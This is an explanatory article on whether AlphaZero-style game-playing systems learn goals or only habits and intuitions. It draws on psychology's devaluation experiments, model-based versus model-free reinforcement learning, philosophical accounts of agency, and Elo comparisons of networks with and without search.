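# Do AlphaZero-style systems learn goals, or only habits and intuitions?

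## How does AlphaZero work, and which parts are learned?

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. The program started with random play, had no human games to copy, and reached a superhuman level in all three games within a day. Its two main components are a neural network, which looks at a position and immediately suggests moves and estimates the result, and a search procedure, which tries out lines of play before the program chooses a move. Training increases a single number called the reward, which here is just the result of the game.

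People describe the trained system as having intuitions and as having a purpose, sometimes on the same page. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program's final results, credits it with "its own intuitions and strategies" and quotes the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler on its "very human sense of consistent purpose". Does self-play for a fixed reward produce something that pursues a goal, or a large store of quick judgements that worked in training? The answer may differ between the network alone and the network with its search, and it matters for predicting what such a system will do under new rules, in unfamiliar positions or against a hostile opponent.

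### Once round the training loop

AlphaZero's network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most record where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it; the rest hold other information, such as castling rights and move counts. A forward pass is one run of the network from position to output, without any search. It produces p, a probability for every legal move, and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. The parts that produce p and v are usually called the policy network and the value network, although in AlphaZero they are two output branches ("heads") on one shared body.

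Next comes Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The name is something of a leftover. Earlier Go programs judged a position partly by playing quick random games from it to the end, and AlphaZero uses v instead. The search grows a tree of positions from the current one, the root. For each move a in each position s it stores the prior P(s,a), which is the policy network's probability for the move; the visit count N(s,a), the number of times the search has gone down that move; and Q(s,a), the average value of everything it has found below. During training AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move it plays. Each simulation starts at the root and, at every position on the way down, follows the move with the highest score on this rule:

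Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to moves in position s, and c sets the weight given to exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move is visited more, so in a long search the choice depends mainly on Q.

The walk stops at a position that is not yet in the tree. The network runs once on that position and outputs priors for its moves and a value v. The search then carries v back up the path, flipping its sign at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other, and averages it into each Q.

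In a made-up example, suppose c = 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has a prior of 0.05, one visit and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.30, and the next simulation tries B. If that simulation returns −0.55, B's average drops to −0.25 and its score to about −0.08, and the search goes back to A. Now suppose move C has a prior of 0.001, no visits and a starting Q of zero. If A's average stays at 0.10, the search won't try C until roughly 11,000 simulations have passed through the position. A low prior can keep the search from trying a good move for a long time, which is why AlphaZero mixes random noise into the root priors during training games.

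When the simulations finish, AlphaZero uses the visit counts to choose a move. In training it samples moves in proportion to their visits, which gives it a variety of games to learn from, and in a match it plays the most visited move. The same network and search play both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game becomes a training example, made up of the position s, the search's visit proportions π, and the result z for the player who was to move. Training adjusts the network on these examples, and the adjusted network plays the next games. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in about nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

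*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.), the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, calls the search a "policy improvement operator" because its visit proportions usually pick much stronger moves than the raw probabilities p that went into it. The network learns to reproduce these stronger moves in a single pass, and the next search improves on them again, starting from the better network. AlphaGo Zero learned some skills in a different order from humans. Ladders, long forced capturing sequences that beginners meet in their first lessons, came surprisingly late in its training.

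### What the network is trained to do

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's two outputs are from their targets:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

The sum runs over the moves a, where πₐ is the share of the search's visits that went to move a and pₐ is the probability the network gave it. The published formula also has a third term, which penalises large network weights to limit overfitting. The first term is smallest, on average, when v equals the mean result of the training games that pass through positions like s. So v forecasts the result of a game between copies of the same program, rather than the result under perfect play or against a different opponent. The second term is smallest when p equals π.

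The second part of the loss trains the policy network to imitate the search, and it does not include the result z. Suppose the search gives 80% of its visits to move A, which had a prior of 0.5, and the program plays A and eventually loses the game. The value part of the loss pulls v down, but the policy part still pulls the probability of A up, from 0.5 towards 0.8.

The original AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human moves. A second stage of training, which AlphaZero doesn't have, then adjusted the network directly on the results of games, raising the probability of moves from games it won.

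Game results still affect the policy indirectly. The search tends to visit moves with higher Q more often, and Q depends on values that the network learned from results. The policy and value heads also share layers, so every correction to v changes layers that the policy head uses. But results provide little direct training signal. Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that an entire game gives the value network only one noisy, binary result, while the policy network gets a target from every searched position.

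### What people wrote and what training produced

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces AlphaZero's overall design, a search function paired with an evaluation function, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts, both written by people. AlphaZero also uses a hand-written search, but it learns its evaluation function.

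| Part of AlphaZero | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Move probabilities p | Training, on the search's visit counts |
| Position value v | Training, on the results of self-play games |
| Rules: legal moves, the position after each move, the end of the game | Programmers |
| Selection rule, averaging of values, choice of move by visits | Programmers |
| Constants in the search, such as c | Automatic tuning for AlphaGo Zero, which AlphaZero mostly reuses |

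The last row is a small qualification. An automatic procedure tuned a few constants in AlphaGo Zero's search to maximise its playing performance, but the search procedure itself stays the same from the first training game to the last. AlphaZero searches ahead because programmers wrote it to do so, so its searching alone is no evidence that training produced planning. It would take experiments on the network to settle whether the network has also learned some look-ahead of its own.

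AlphaZero's hand-written search averages the network's evaluations of all the positions it has examined below a move. Traditional chess engines instead work out the best line for both sides and pass its value up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. Silver and Hubert's team argue that averaging tends to cancel out the network's individual errors. It would not cancel errors that the network makes in the same direction across a whole family of similar positions.

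### Where the reward enters

AlphaZero uses game results in both training and search. In training, the result is the value network's target, written as z in the loss. During search, when a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero scores it by the rules and passes the true result up the tree in place of the network's estimate. A checkmate found by the search counts as exactly +1 for the side that delivers it, regardless of what the value network would have estimated.

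The game result z is used only in training. Afterwards, the weights are fixed and the network receives no reward as input. The search still uses the true result when a line reaches the end of the game, but a few hundred simulations from an opening position will seldom get that far. In the opening, the search therefore relies almost entirely on v, a learned estimate of the reward. Whether that is enough to make the whole system an optimiser of the reward is a separate question.

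Game results also influenced AlphaGo Zero's training in a third, coarser way. Each new version of its network played 400 games against the best version so far, and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it in generating training games. AlphaZero skips this contest and generates games with its latest network.

The programmers set the reward for a win at +1 whether it takes 20 moves or 200, and in Go whether the margin is half a point or fifty, so nothing in the reward favours quick or crushing wins. Chess games that ran past a maximum length counted as draws. In Go, the training games used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal rule set that gives a definite score even if play stops before the players have settled their borders, while AlphaGo Zero's matches used Chinese scoring. Training therefore optimised for something very close, though not identical, to "winning at Go" as a human player would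 understand it.

### The family of systems

Several relatives of AlphaZero appear in the research, and they differ in ways that matter for the question.

- AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, started from human games and used separate policy and value networks.
- AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone with a single two-headed network, and beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0.
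- AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go, with a separately trained network for each game.
- MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe, learns its own model of the game and searches inside that model.
- KataGo is Wu's open Go system of the AlphaZero type, which reached the top level with about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable projects.
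- Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open recreation of AlphaZero for chess.

AlphaZero's search uses the real result when it reaches the end of a game, but MuZero's search does not. Programmers still wrote MuZero's search, but it can use the rules only at the root, to rule out illegal moves. Further down, the network predicts what follows each move, and the search always uses the network's value, even at the end of a game. MuZero's search can therefore recognize checkmate only through what the network learned in training.

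KataGo keeps AlphaZero's selection rule and still trains its network on visit counts and game results. Its loss measures the error in the predicted result with a logarithm, as the policy part of the loss does, instead of a square. It adds further training targets, including the final score and which player owns each point of the board at the end. The search makes some visits purely to explore, and KataGo subtracts most of these from the visit counts before training the policy on them. Wu also varied the rules and board size during training, so a single KataGo network can play a range of Go variants that AlphaZero was not trained on.

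Leela has moved furthest from the original network design. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how it works now. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a unit of input. Its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and a third head estimates how many moves remain. The search follows AlphaZero's rule, with a c that grows slowly as visits accumulate. It gives checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule their exact scores, without using the network. It can also use the third head's estimate to add a small bonus for shorter wins, which the plain reward does not do. The paper studies T82, a Leela network with about 95 million parameters. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines another, BT4.

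The newest Leela networks do not learn from their own self-play. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on stored games from an April 2024 self-play run, in which an older network searched 600 positions per move. The new network learned to predict the older system's visit counts and game results, and became stronger than the network that produced the games. Using other networks of the same design, trained in the same way, Leela won several computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish, the usual champion. The policy network is therefore trained entirely by imitating a search that another network guided.

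### Elo ratings

Most comparisons of strength use Elo, a rating system from competitive chess. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If player A is rated D points above player B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Human chess ratings range from roughly 500 for weak players to about 3,000 for the best, though the exact figures depend on which players are being rated.

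A program's rating can depend heavily on its opponents and how long they have to think. Playing without search on the website Lichess, the same T82 policy network earned ratings of 2,306 in one-to-two-minute "bullet" games, 2,099 in blitz and 2,237 in the slower rapid pool. Ratings based only on games between versions of one program come out unrealistically high, so the AlphaGo Zero team included matches against human professionals when computing theirs.

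Draws also distort the scale. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the AlphaZero paper, reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. By the formula, its lead is only about 52 points. In shogi, where draws are rare, it won 91% of its games against the program Elmo, which gives a lead of roughly 400 points.

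## What separates a goal from a habit or an intuition?

AlphaZero's policy network proposes a move immediately, while the search around it compares moves by where they lead. This resembles the everyday difference between acting out of habit and acting for a purpose. Psychologists have spent decades defining that difference in ways they can test in animals, which can't explain why they do things, and most of these definitions also apply to game-playing programs.

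In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed if the animal knows what the action brings about and wants that outcome when it chooses. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because of past experience, so it persists after the animal stops wanting the outcome.

An intuition is a fast judgement that a person or program makes without working through the consequences. A habit is a behaviour that continues even when its outcome has lost its appeal, as when a driver who plans to go to the beach on a Saturday turns towards the office. A system can rely heavily on intuitions and still pursue a goal, because "intuition" describes only how a judgement is made. For example, a chess master can see at a glance that an endgame is hopeless and deliberately steer clear of it.

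### The outcome-devaluation experiment

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food looks purposeful. It may press because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. As long as the food stays attractive, both explanations predict the same behaviour. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) distinguished between them by giving rats an aversion to the food.

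1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind, which arrived whatever they did.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and the experimenters counted the presses.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an experiment on rats that had worked a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets by pairing eating them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. These rats then pressed the lever less than the control rats did.

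The control group had an equally strong aversion to the other food, so a general effect of illness can't explain the gap. The lever gave no pellets during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. A rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately, that pressing brought pellets and that the pellets were now disgusting.

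*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats press less for a devalued food after moderate practice but keep pressing after extensive practice. It also reports five attempts to produce the same shift in people, all of which failed. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six training trials and the others 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and checked whether they still pressed that pedal. The students with more practice showed no stronger habit. Only one earlier human study had found an effect of extra training. So AlphaZero's 44 million training games don't, by themselves, make its play habitual.

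The test can also give different answers for different parts of one behaviour. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. A single bout of illness after drinking it reduced the second action, but the rats kept performing the first until they had tasted the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick drop in the second action to a simpler process, a learned attraction to whatever goes with the reward. The first action depended on the rats' own experience of how much they now liked the sugar. An animal has to register a change in an outcome's value in some way before that change can affect its choices.

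### Model-based and model-free control

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, offered a way to turn this contrast into algorithms. Dolan and Dayan trace how researchers matched goal-directed action with model-based control and habit with model-free control. A model-based learner has a model of its surroundings, meaning a record of which action leads from which situation to which. At each choice it builds a tree of possible futures, adds up what the outcomes along each branch are worth now, and takes the best branch. A model-free learner skips the tree. It keeps a stored value Q(s,a) for each action a in each situation s, and corrects that value after each step by some fraction of a prediction error:

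R + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

R is the reward just received. Q(s′,a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation, and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a reward arrives after several steps, the correction passes credit for it back through those steps, one at a time.

Suppose a rat at a junction has learned that food worth 10 lies to the left and water worth 4 to the right. The experimenter then feeds it until food is worth nothing to it. A model-based rat works out that left leads to food, that food is now worth 0, and that water is still worth 4, so it turns right on the next run. A model-free rat stores only what each turn has been worth in the past, so it still has 10 for left and 4 for right. If each trip left moves the stored value a tenth of the way to 0, the rat has to go left nine times before that value drops below 4.

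People seem to use both methods. In an experiment by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that Dolan and Dayan describe, each first choice usually led to one of two second-stage options and occasionally to the other. When a rare transition leads to a reward, a model-free learner repeats its first choice because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner switches, because the other first choice leads more often to the second-stage option that produced the reward. A mixture of the two best explained what people did, and the balance varied widely between individuals. Some evidence also suggests that the model-based system trains the model-free one.

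AlphaZero is designed so that its search, which uses the rules of the game as its model, trains the policy network. The value network resembles the model-free rat's stored values, although it learns from the final result of each game instead of passing credit back step by step. If the programmers changed what counts as a win, the value network would keep predicting wins under the old definition until they retrained it.

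### Is a stored value a habit?

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues dispute the match between habits and model-free learning in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. They point out that a model-free learner still chooses actions for the value it expects from them. Older theories of habit didn't require an animal to expect any value. It simply repeated what it had often done in a situation, whether or not that had turned out well. They would therefore count both model-free and model-based reinforcement learning as goal-directed control, and keep the word "habit" for repetition that doesn't involve values.

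Part of the case for separating habits from learned values comes from the brain. Damage to different regions can make a rat's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, so the two seem to depend on separate brain systems. Most studies of model-based and model-free learning instead find overlapping activity, mainly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour. The rest of the case comes from simulations. In one simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, and after 1,000 trials the two swap. The part of the simulated agent that tracks values soon prefers B. The habit part strengthens whatever the agent has just done, so it keeps favouring A long after the swap, until B has become the usual choice. *Habits without values* (2019) presents a model of this kind and shows that it reproduces the classic results, including insensitivity to devaluation. The devaluation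 experiment alone can't decide between this account and the model-free one, since both predict that a well-practised rat will keep pressing the lever.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* raises the same objection to studies that use model-free learning as a stand-in for habit. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* found in an experiment that people both used model-free learning and planned over whole sequences of actions, treating each sequence as a single unit. It concludes that "habit" probably covers several strategies.

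Amitai Shenhav, one of Miller's co-authors, explained why the dispute matters in practice in The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). If habits rest on values, relearning the value of the outcome should be enough to change them; otherwise, the behaviour itself has to be relearned.

AlphaZero's network contains something close to each. The policy network learns to copy the search's choices whether the program wins or loses, which is very nearly the value-free repetition that Miller and colleagues describe. In their model, too, the habit system copies actions that the goal-directed system chose. The value network, by contrast, learns only values. If the programmers changed the reward and resumed training, the value network would learn directly from the new results, but the policy network would follow only after the search, guided by the new values,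 began choosing different moves.

The policy network is only partly like Miller's simulated habit. It learns to copy how the search divided its visits among all the moves, which carries more information than the single move played. It also generalises to positions that were not in its training data, while Miller's simulated habit involves repeating the same two actions.

### A planner can fail the test too

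An animal that keeps working for a devalued food may still be planning. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) simulated a rat with no habits and no stored action values. Before each choice, the rat uses a model to work out the consequences. It also sorts its experiences into contexts, as a person might conclude that different rules apply at home and at work, and keeps a separate record of what leads to what in each context.

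The simulated rat learned to press a lever for food and then learned that the food made it ill. When both happened in the same context, it pressed less than a control that had experienced illness without the food. When the illness came in a different context, it pressed as much as the control did. It had associated the food's link to illness with that other context, so it didn't use the link when deciding whether to press the lever. The rat could still show an aversion when it met the food by itself, a pattern that researchers had previously taken to rule out planning. Longer training could also make the rat's planning look like habit, even when the context stayed the same.

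A failed devaluation test shows that the outcome's new value did not affect the agent's choice, but not why. The agent may have no model of consequences, or it may have planned with a model that left out the change.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between direct and amortised optimisation, terms borrowed from statistics. Direct optimisation works out the best answer for each new case. Amortised optimisation learns a function from many solved cases and uses that function to answer later ones. The word "amortised" refers to spreading a cost over time. Solving the cases and fitting the function takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little.

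If U(s,a) measures how good move a is in position s, the two look like this:

- Direct: in position s, find the move a\* that makes U(s,a) largest.
- Amortised: over a stock of solved positions, find the settings φ that make the average error between a\* and f(s; φ) smallest. In a new position, output f(s; φ).

The direct method uses U at the moment of choice, whereas the amortised method has already used it to produce the stored answers, and the function f contains no separate term for U that anyone could change afterwards. In AlphaZero, f is the policy network, φ stands for its weights, the solved positions are those the search has examined, and the error is the second term of the loss.

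The methods also respond differently to extra computation. A direct optimiser with unlimited time would find the best move in any position. An amortised optimiser with unlimited training on a fixed set of answers would reproduce the pattern in those answers, including the mistakes. AlphaZero avoids this by replacing the answers with new ones throughout training.

AlphaZero's search isn't purely direct, because it relies on the learned priors and the value estimate v. Amortised training also doesn't determine how the network produces its answers, since learning a calculation may be a good way to fit difficult ones. The distinction between direct and amortised separates answers a system computes on the spot from answers it has learned, but doesn't establish what the system is trying to achieve, if anything.

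### Does a goal require search?

Suppose there are two programs for noughts and crosses. One works through every continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move. The other looks up its move in a table that someone filled in by running the first program on every position. They play identically, yet most people would say that only the program that searches is trying to win.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin treats search as important but doesn't think a system needs it to have a goal. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems that search forward with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. AlphaZero seems to fit that description when it uses search, but its policy network alone doesn't seem to, unless it has learned to look ahead internally.

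*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets weaker requirements for a more basic kind of agency. It starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings through an internal state that tracks that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs. Butlin concludes that the condition is too weak, because a photo-labeller doesn't pursue anything. He adds that the system must produce outputs because of what they lead to later. AlexNet fails this requirement because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the score alone, meets it because it learns to make moves that earn nothing immediately but make it possible to score later. On Butlin's account,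 DQN therefore has a goal, even though it has no model and does no search.

AlphaZero's policy network is hard to classify by this standard. It learns from positions paired with correct answers, just as AlexNet learned from labelled photos. But the answers come from a search that weighs moves by their later results, and the program's moves determine which positions it meets next, so the training loop as a whole does favour moves for what they lead to. The newest Leela networks are even harder to classify. Monroe and colleagues trained theirs entirely on stored games, so the network's outputs during training had no effect on what it saw next. Taken strictly, Butlin's criterion groups that network with AlexNet, even though it plays better than the network whose games it learned from. Butlin ties having a goal to a system's own history of learning or selection, so it would take a further argument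 to show that the network inherits the purpose of the system it copied.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) goes further than Butlin's basic agency by arguing that model-free systems can have intent. "System 1" is a popular name for fast, automatic thinking. The paper concedes that this view goes against the ordinary idea of intent, which suggests planning and some grasp of cause and effect. The question matters partly for legal and ethical reasons, since some harms, such as deception, require intent by definition.

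AI safety researchers have had a similar argument. The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* takes the psychologists' contrast between habits and goals, as presented in a reinforcement-learning textbook, and compares it with the goal-directedness that worries safety researchers. It finds the two linked, though perhaps not the same. A commenter replied that powerful model-free systems usually seem goal-directed as well, and gave AlphaZero without its tree search as an example. Even a simple program that gets out of a maze by keeping its right hand on the wall seemed somewhat goal-directed to the commenter, although it contains no obvious model. On this view, there is no sharp line between habit and goal-directedness.

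The reply relies on the systems' behaviour looking purposeful, but the lookup table for noughts and crosses would look just as purposeful. That appearance doesn't show that a bare network would pass a devaluation test. The point about a continuous range is stronger. Dolan and Dayan also describe model-based and model-free control as two ends of a spectrum, and several ways of choosing a chess move fall along it.

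| Way of choosing a move | Worked out on the spot | Learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Play the policy network's most probable move | One forward pass | Which moves earlier searches favoured |
| Try each legal move and keep the one whose resulting position v rates best | Consequences one move ahead | How earlier games turned out |
| Run AlphaZero's full search | Consequences many moves ahead, along selected lines | Which lines to examine, and how to judge where they stop |
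| Search every line to the end of the game | All consequences | Nothing |

Exhaustive search is out of reach for chess, so every practical program that looks ahead also needs some way of judging unfinished games.

### Four tests for a game-playing system

The devaluation experiment for a game program is to change what counts as winning. Suppose the programmers decide that the player who gets checkmated now wins. They can't retrain the network, because the test has to show what the system does with what it has already learned. Adams and Dickinson's lever delivered no food during the test for the same reason. If the system adapts at once to an aim it was never trained on, its choices must depend on what the outcome is worth now.

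Failing to adapt to a changed reward is weaker evidence than adapting to it. AlphaZero's network has no input for the reward, so its move probabilities stay the same when the programmers change it, whereas Balleine's rats could taste the sugar again. The search could use the new score wherever a line ends in checkmate, but elsewhere it would still rely on v, which predicts the old kind of win. Reversing the sign of v wouldn't fully fix this. The reversed value estimates who would lose between two players who are both trying to give checkmate, which is a poor guide to a game in which both are trying to receive it. Success can also mislead if training included several aims and the network received the current one as an input, because it may have learned a separate set of responses for each. The experimenter therefore has to test an aim that training left out.

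**Another test changes the rules but keeps the aim.** Psychologists run a similar test on rats. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they make the food equally available without pressing, and a goal-directed rat presses less. In chess, the programmers might forbid castling or let pawns move sideways. A system that works out consequences from the current rules can adjust immediately, while stored responses still fit the old game. The test measures knowledge of what actions lead to, separately from whether the outcome is wanted.

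A system may play poorly under new rules because it doesn't look ahead, or because it looks ahead correctly but misjudges the unfamiliar positions it reaches. MuZero could also play poorly because its search relies on a learned model of the game. Beyond the first move, it would plan by the old rules until someone retrained it, like the simulated rat of Garrett and colleagues, which planned with a model that left out the relevant change.

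One test is to give the program more time to think. A network that chooses its move in a single forward pass uses a fixed amount of computation, so extra time doesn't help it. If a program plays better with 10,000 simulations per move than with 100, some of its strength comes from working out moves during the game. The size of the gain shows roughly how much, at that level of play and against those opponents.

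If a system plays better when given more time to think, the extra thinking is helping it pursue whatever its search scores, which may be a win or a flawed estimate of one. The improvement also doesn't show that training produced a planner, because people wrote AlphaZero's search. A lack of improvement is ambiguous too, because the first guess may already have been the best move. And this test can't detect look-ahead within a single forward pass, because nobody can lengthen that pass in a finished network.

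Looking inside a system can help separate goals from habits, because two systems that behave identically can still work differently, as the noughts-and-crosses programs do. Dolan and Dayan report a study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which people planned through a branching three-step decision while in a brain scanner. Activity in one brain region, the caudate, followed the values of the branches they were considering, while activity in another, the putamen, followed stored values for choices they had practised many times.

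Researchers can examine an artificial network more closely than a brain, because they can read and change any number in it. They can check whether the network represents future moves, alter that representation, and see whether its choice of move changes. They need to alter the representation because a network may contain information about a future move without using it to choose the present one. Failing to find such information is only weak evidence that it is absent, since the network may store it in a form that nobody thought to look for. A network that does use future moves has met only the condition about knowing what an action brings about. To test whether it also chooses moves for the sake of the result, researchers would have to find where it represents a win, change how much that win counts, and see whether its moves change accordingly.

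## How much of the play comes from the network and how much from search?

The most direct way to measure what search contributes is to switch it off. The network still gives every legal move a probability, so the program can simply play the most probable one, and researchers can measure in a tournament how much strength it has lost. They have tried this on several members of the AlphaZero family and found that the network alone plays well but is much weaker than the same network with search.

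### Go: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) tested the parts of the original AlphaGo separately. Without any search, its policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and played at the level of a good amateur. The best earlier network, trained only to predict human moves, had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

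The full AlphaGo evaluated the positions its search reached with both its value network and quick games played out to the end. Without the quick games, it was still stronger than every other Go program. The version that averaged the two evaluations won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

AlphaGo's search worked better with a policy network that was weaker on its own. This network had only learned to imitate human moves. After further training on game results, a later version beat it more than 80% of the time when neither used search. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose among a range of promising moves, while training on results narrows the network towards a single best one. That would leave the search fewer alternatives to compare.

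Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's bare network, without search, in a tournament. It rated 3,055 Elo, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means that the bare network would score about one point in 210,000 games. That figure is an untested extrapolation, since the ratings depend on a chain of opponents in between. The bare network was still strong. It rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

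### Chess: AlphaZero and Leela

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela each played in three forms. The first played the move the policy network ranked highest. The second tried every legal move and chose the one that led to the position the value network rated best. The third used 400 simulations of search. Monroe and colleagues later tested their own Leela network in almost the same way, but without a version that used search.

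| Network | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, T82 network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, network of Monroe and colleagues | 2,374 | 2,466 | not tested |

Researchers usually call the value-only player "searchless" too, but it uses the rules of chess to look one move ahead. This adds between 92 and 215 Elo points, and the 400 simulations add another 440 to 478. By the Elo formula, T82's policy network would score about 4% against T82 with search.

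A single forward pass through a newer network can achieve much of what once required search. The newest Leela policy in the table is within 100 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, half the number AlphaZero used for each move in training. It also solves 93.5% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 56.1% for AlphaZero's policy network alone and 95.6% with search. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution.

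A better network matters less once search is added. Monroe and colleagues' network was 278 rating points stronger than an older Leela network of similar size when both played from their policies alone, but only a little over 100 points stronger when both used Leela's full search. Search probably makes up for some of the weaker network's errors, although frequent draws between very strong programs also shrink rating gaps.

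### Why one network has ratings of 2,895 and 2,299

The best-known example of chess without search is a network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. Its rating is 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site, and 2,299 in an engine tournament.

This network learned from a search engine's evaluations rather than by self-play. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine, Stockfish, spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict the evaluations. It scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Stockfish did the direct optimisation, and the network is an amortised copy of it. The network is much weaker than Stockfish, which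 rates 2,711 in the tournament with the same twentieth of a second for each legal move.

People and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so their two rating scales may have drifted apart. Ruoss and colleagues offer two other explanations. People tend to resign lost games while bots play on, which hurts a network that is bad at finishing off won games. A chess master who looked at the network's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do. Ruoss and colleagues did not measure how much each explanation contributes.

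Ruoss and colleagues set the overall level of the tournament ratings by giving their network the 2,299 it had earned against bots on Lichess, so the tournament is not an independent check on the lower figure. Monroe and colleagues then tied their scale to the same number. The figures in the table are therefore useful for comparing programs but give little evidence of how any of them would do against a human master. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of serious human chess.

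The 2,895 rating also includes some help from Stockfish's search. When the network and Stockfish both gave all five of the network's top moves a winning chance above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. Ruoss and colleagues added this rule because the network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning.

### Strong play and habit

These results show that the network does more than store replies to familiar positions. Chess positions rarely repeat after the opening. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data of Ruoss and colleagues, yet their network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It can therefore apply what it learned to new positions, at least in ordinary chess. Games that start with the pieces shuffled are a harder test. Finding out whether a forward pass includes any look-ahead requires experiments on the network's internals.

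Strong play could still be habit in the psychologists' sense, because all these ratings come from games played for the outcome that training rewarded. A well-practised rat can also be good at pressing a lever out of habit. If the aim of the game changed, Leela's policy network would still favour the same moves, whether its rating was 1,500 or 3,500.

The network's trouble with finishing games shows that accurate judgements of single positions don't automatically add up to carrying out a plan. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded every such position as a 100% chance of winning. In one game, a version of their network could force mate in three or in five. Both moves had the top score, and it played the slower one. The network has no record of its own previous moves, so it can start one winning line, switch to another, and eventually draw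 or even lose, though every move may be good by its own estimate. This is partly due to how the team labelled the data, so it need not happen to every network without search.

### Exchanging search for training

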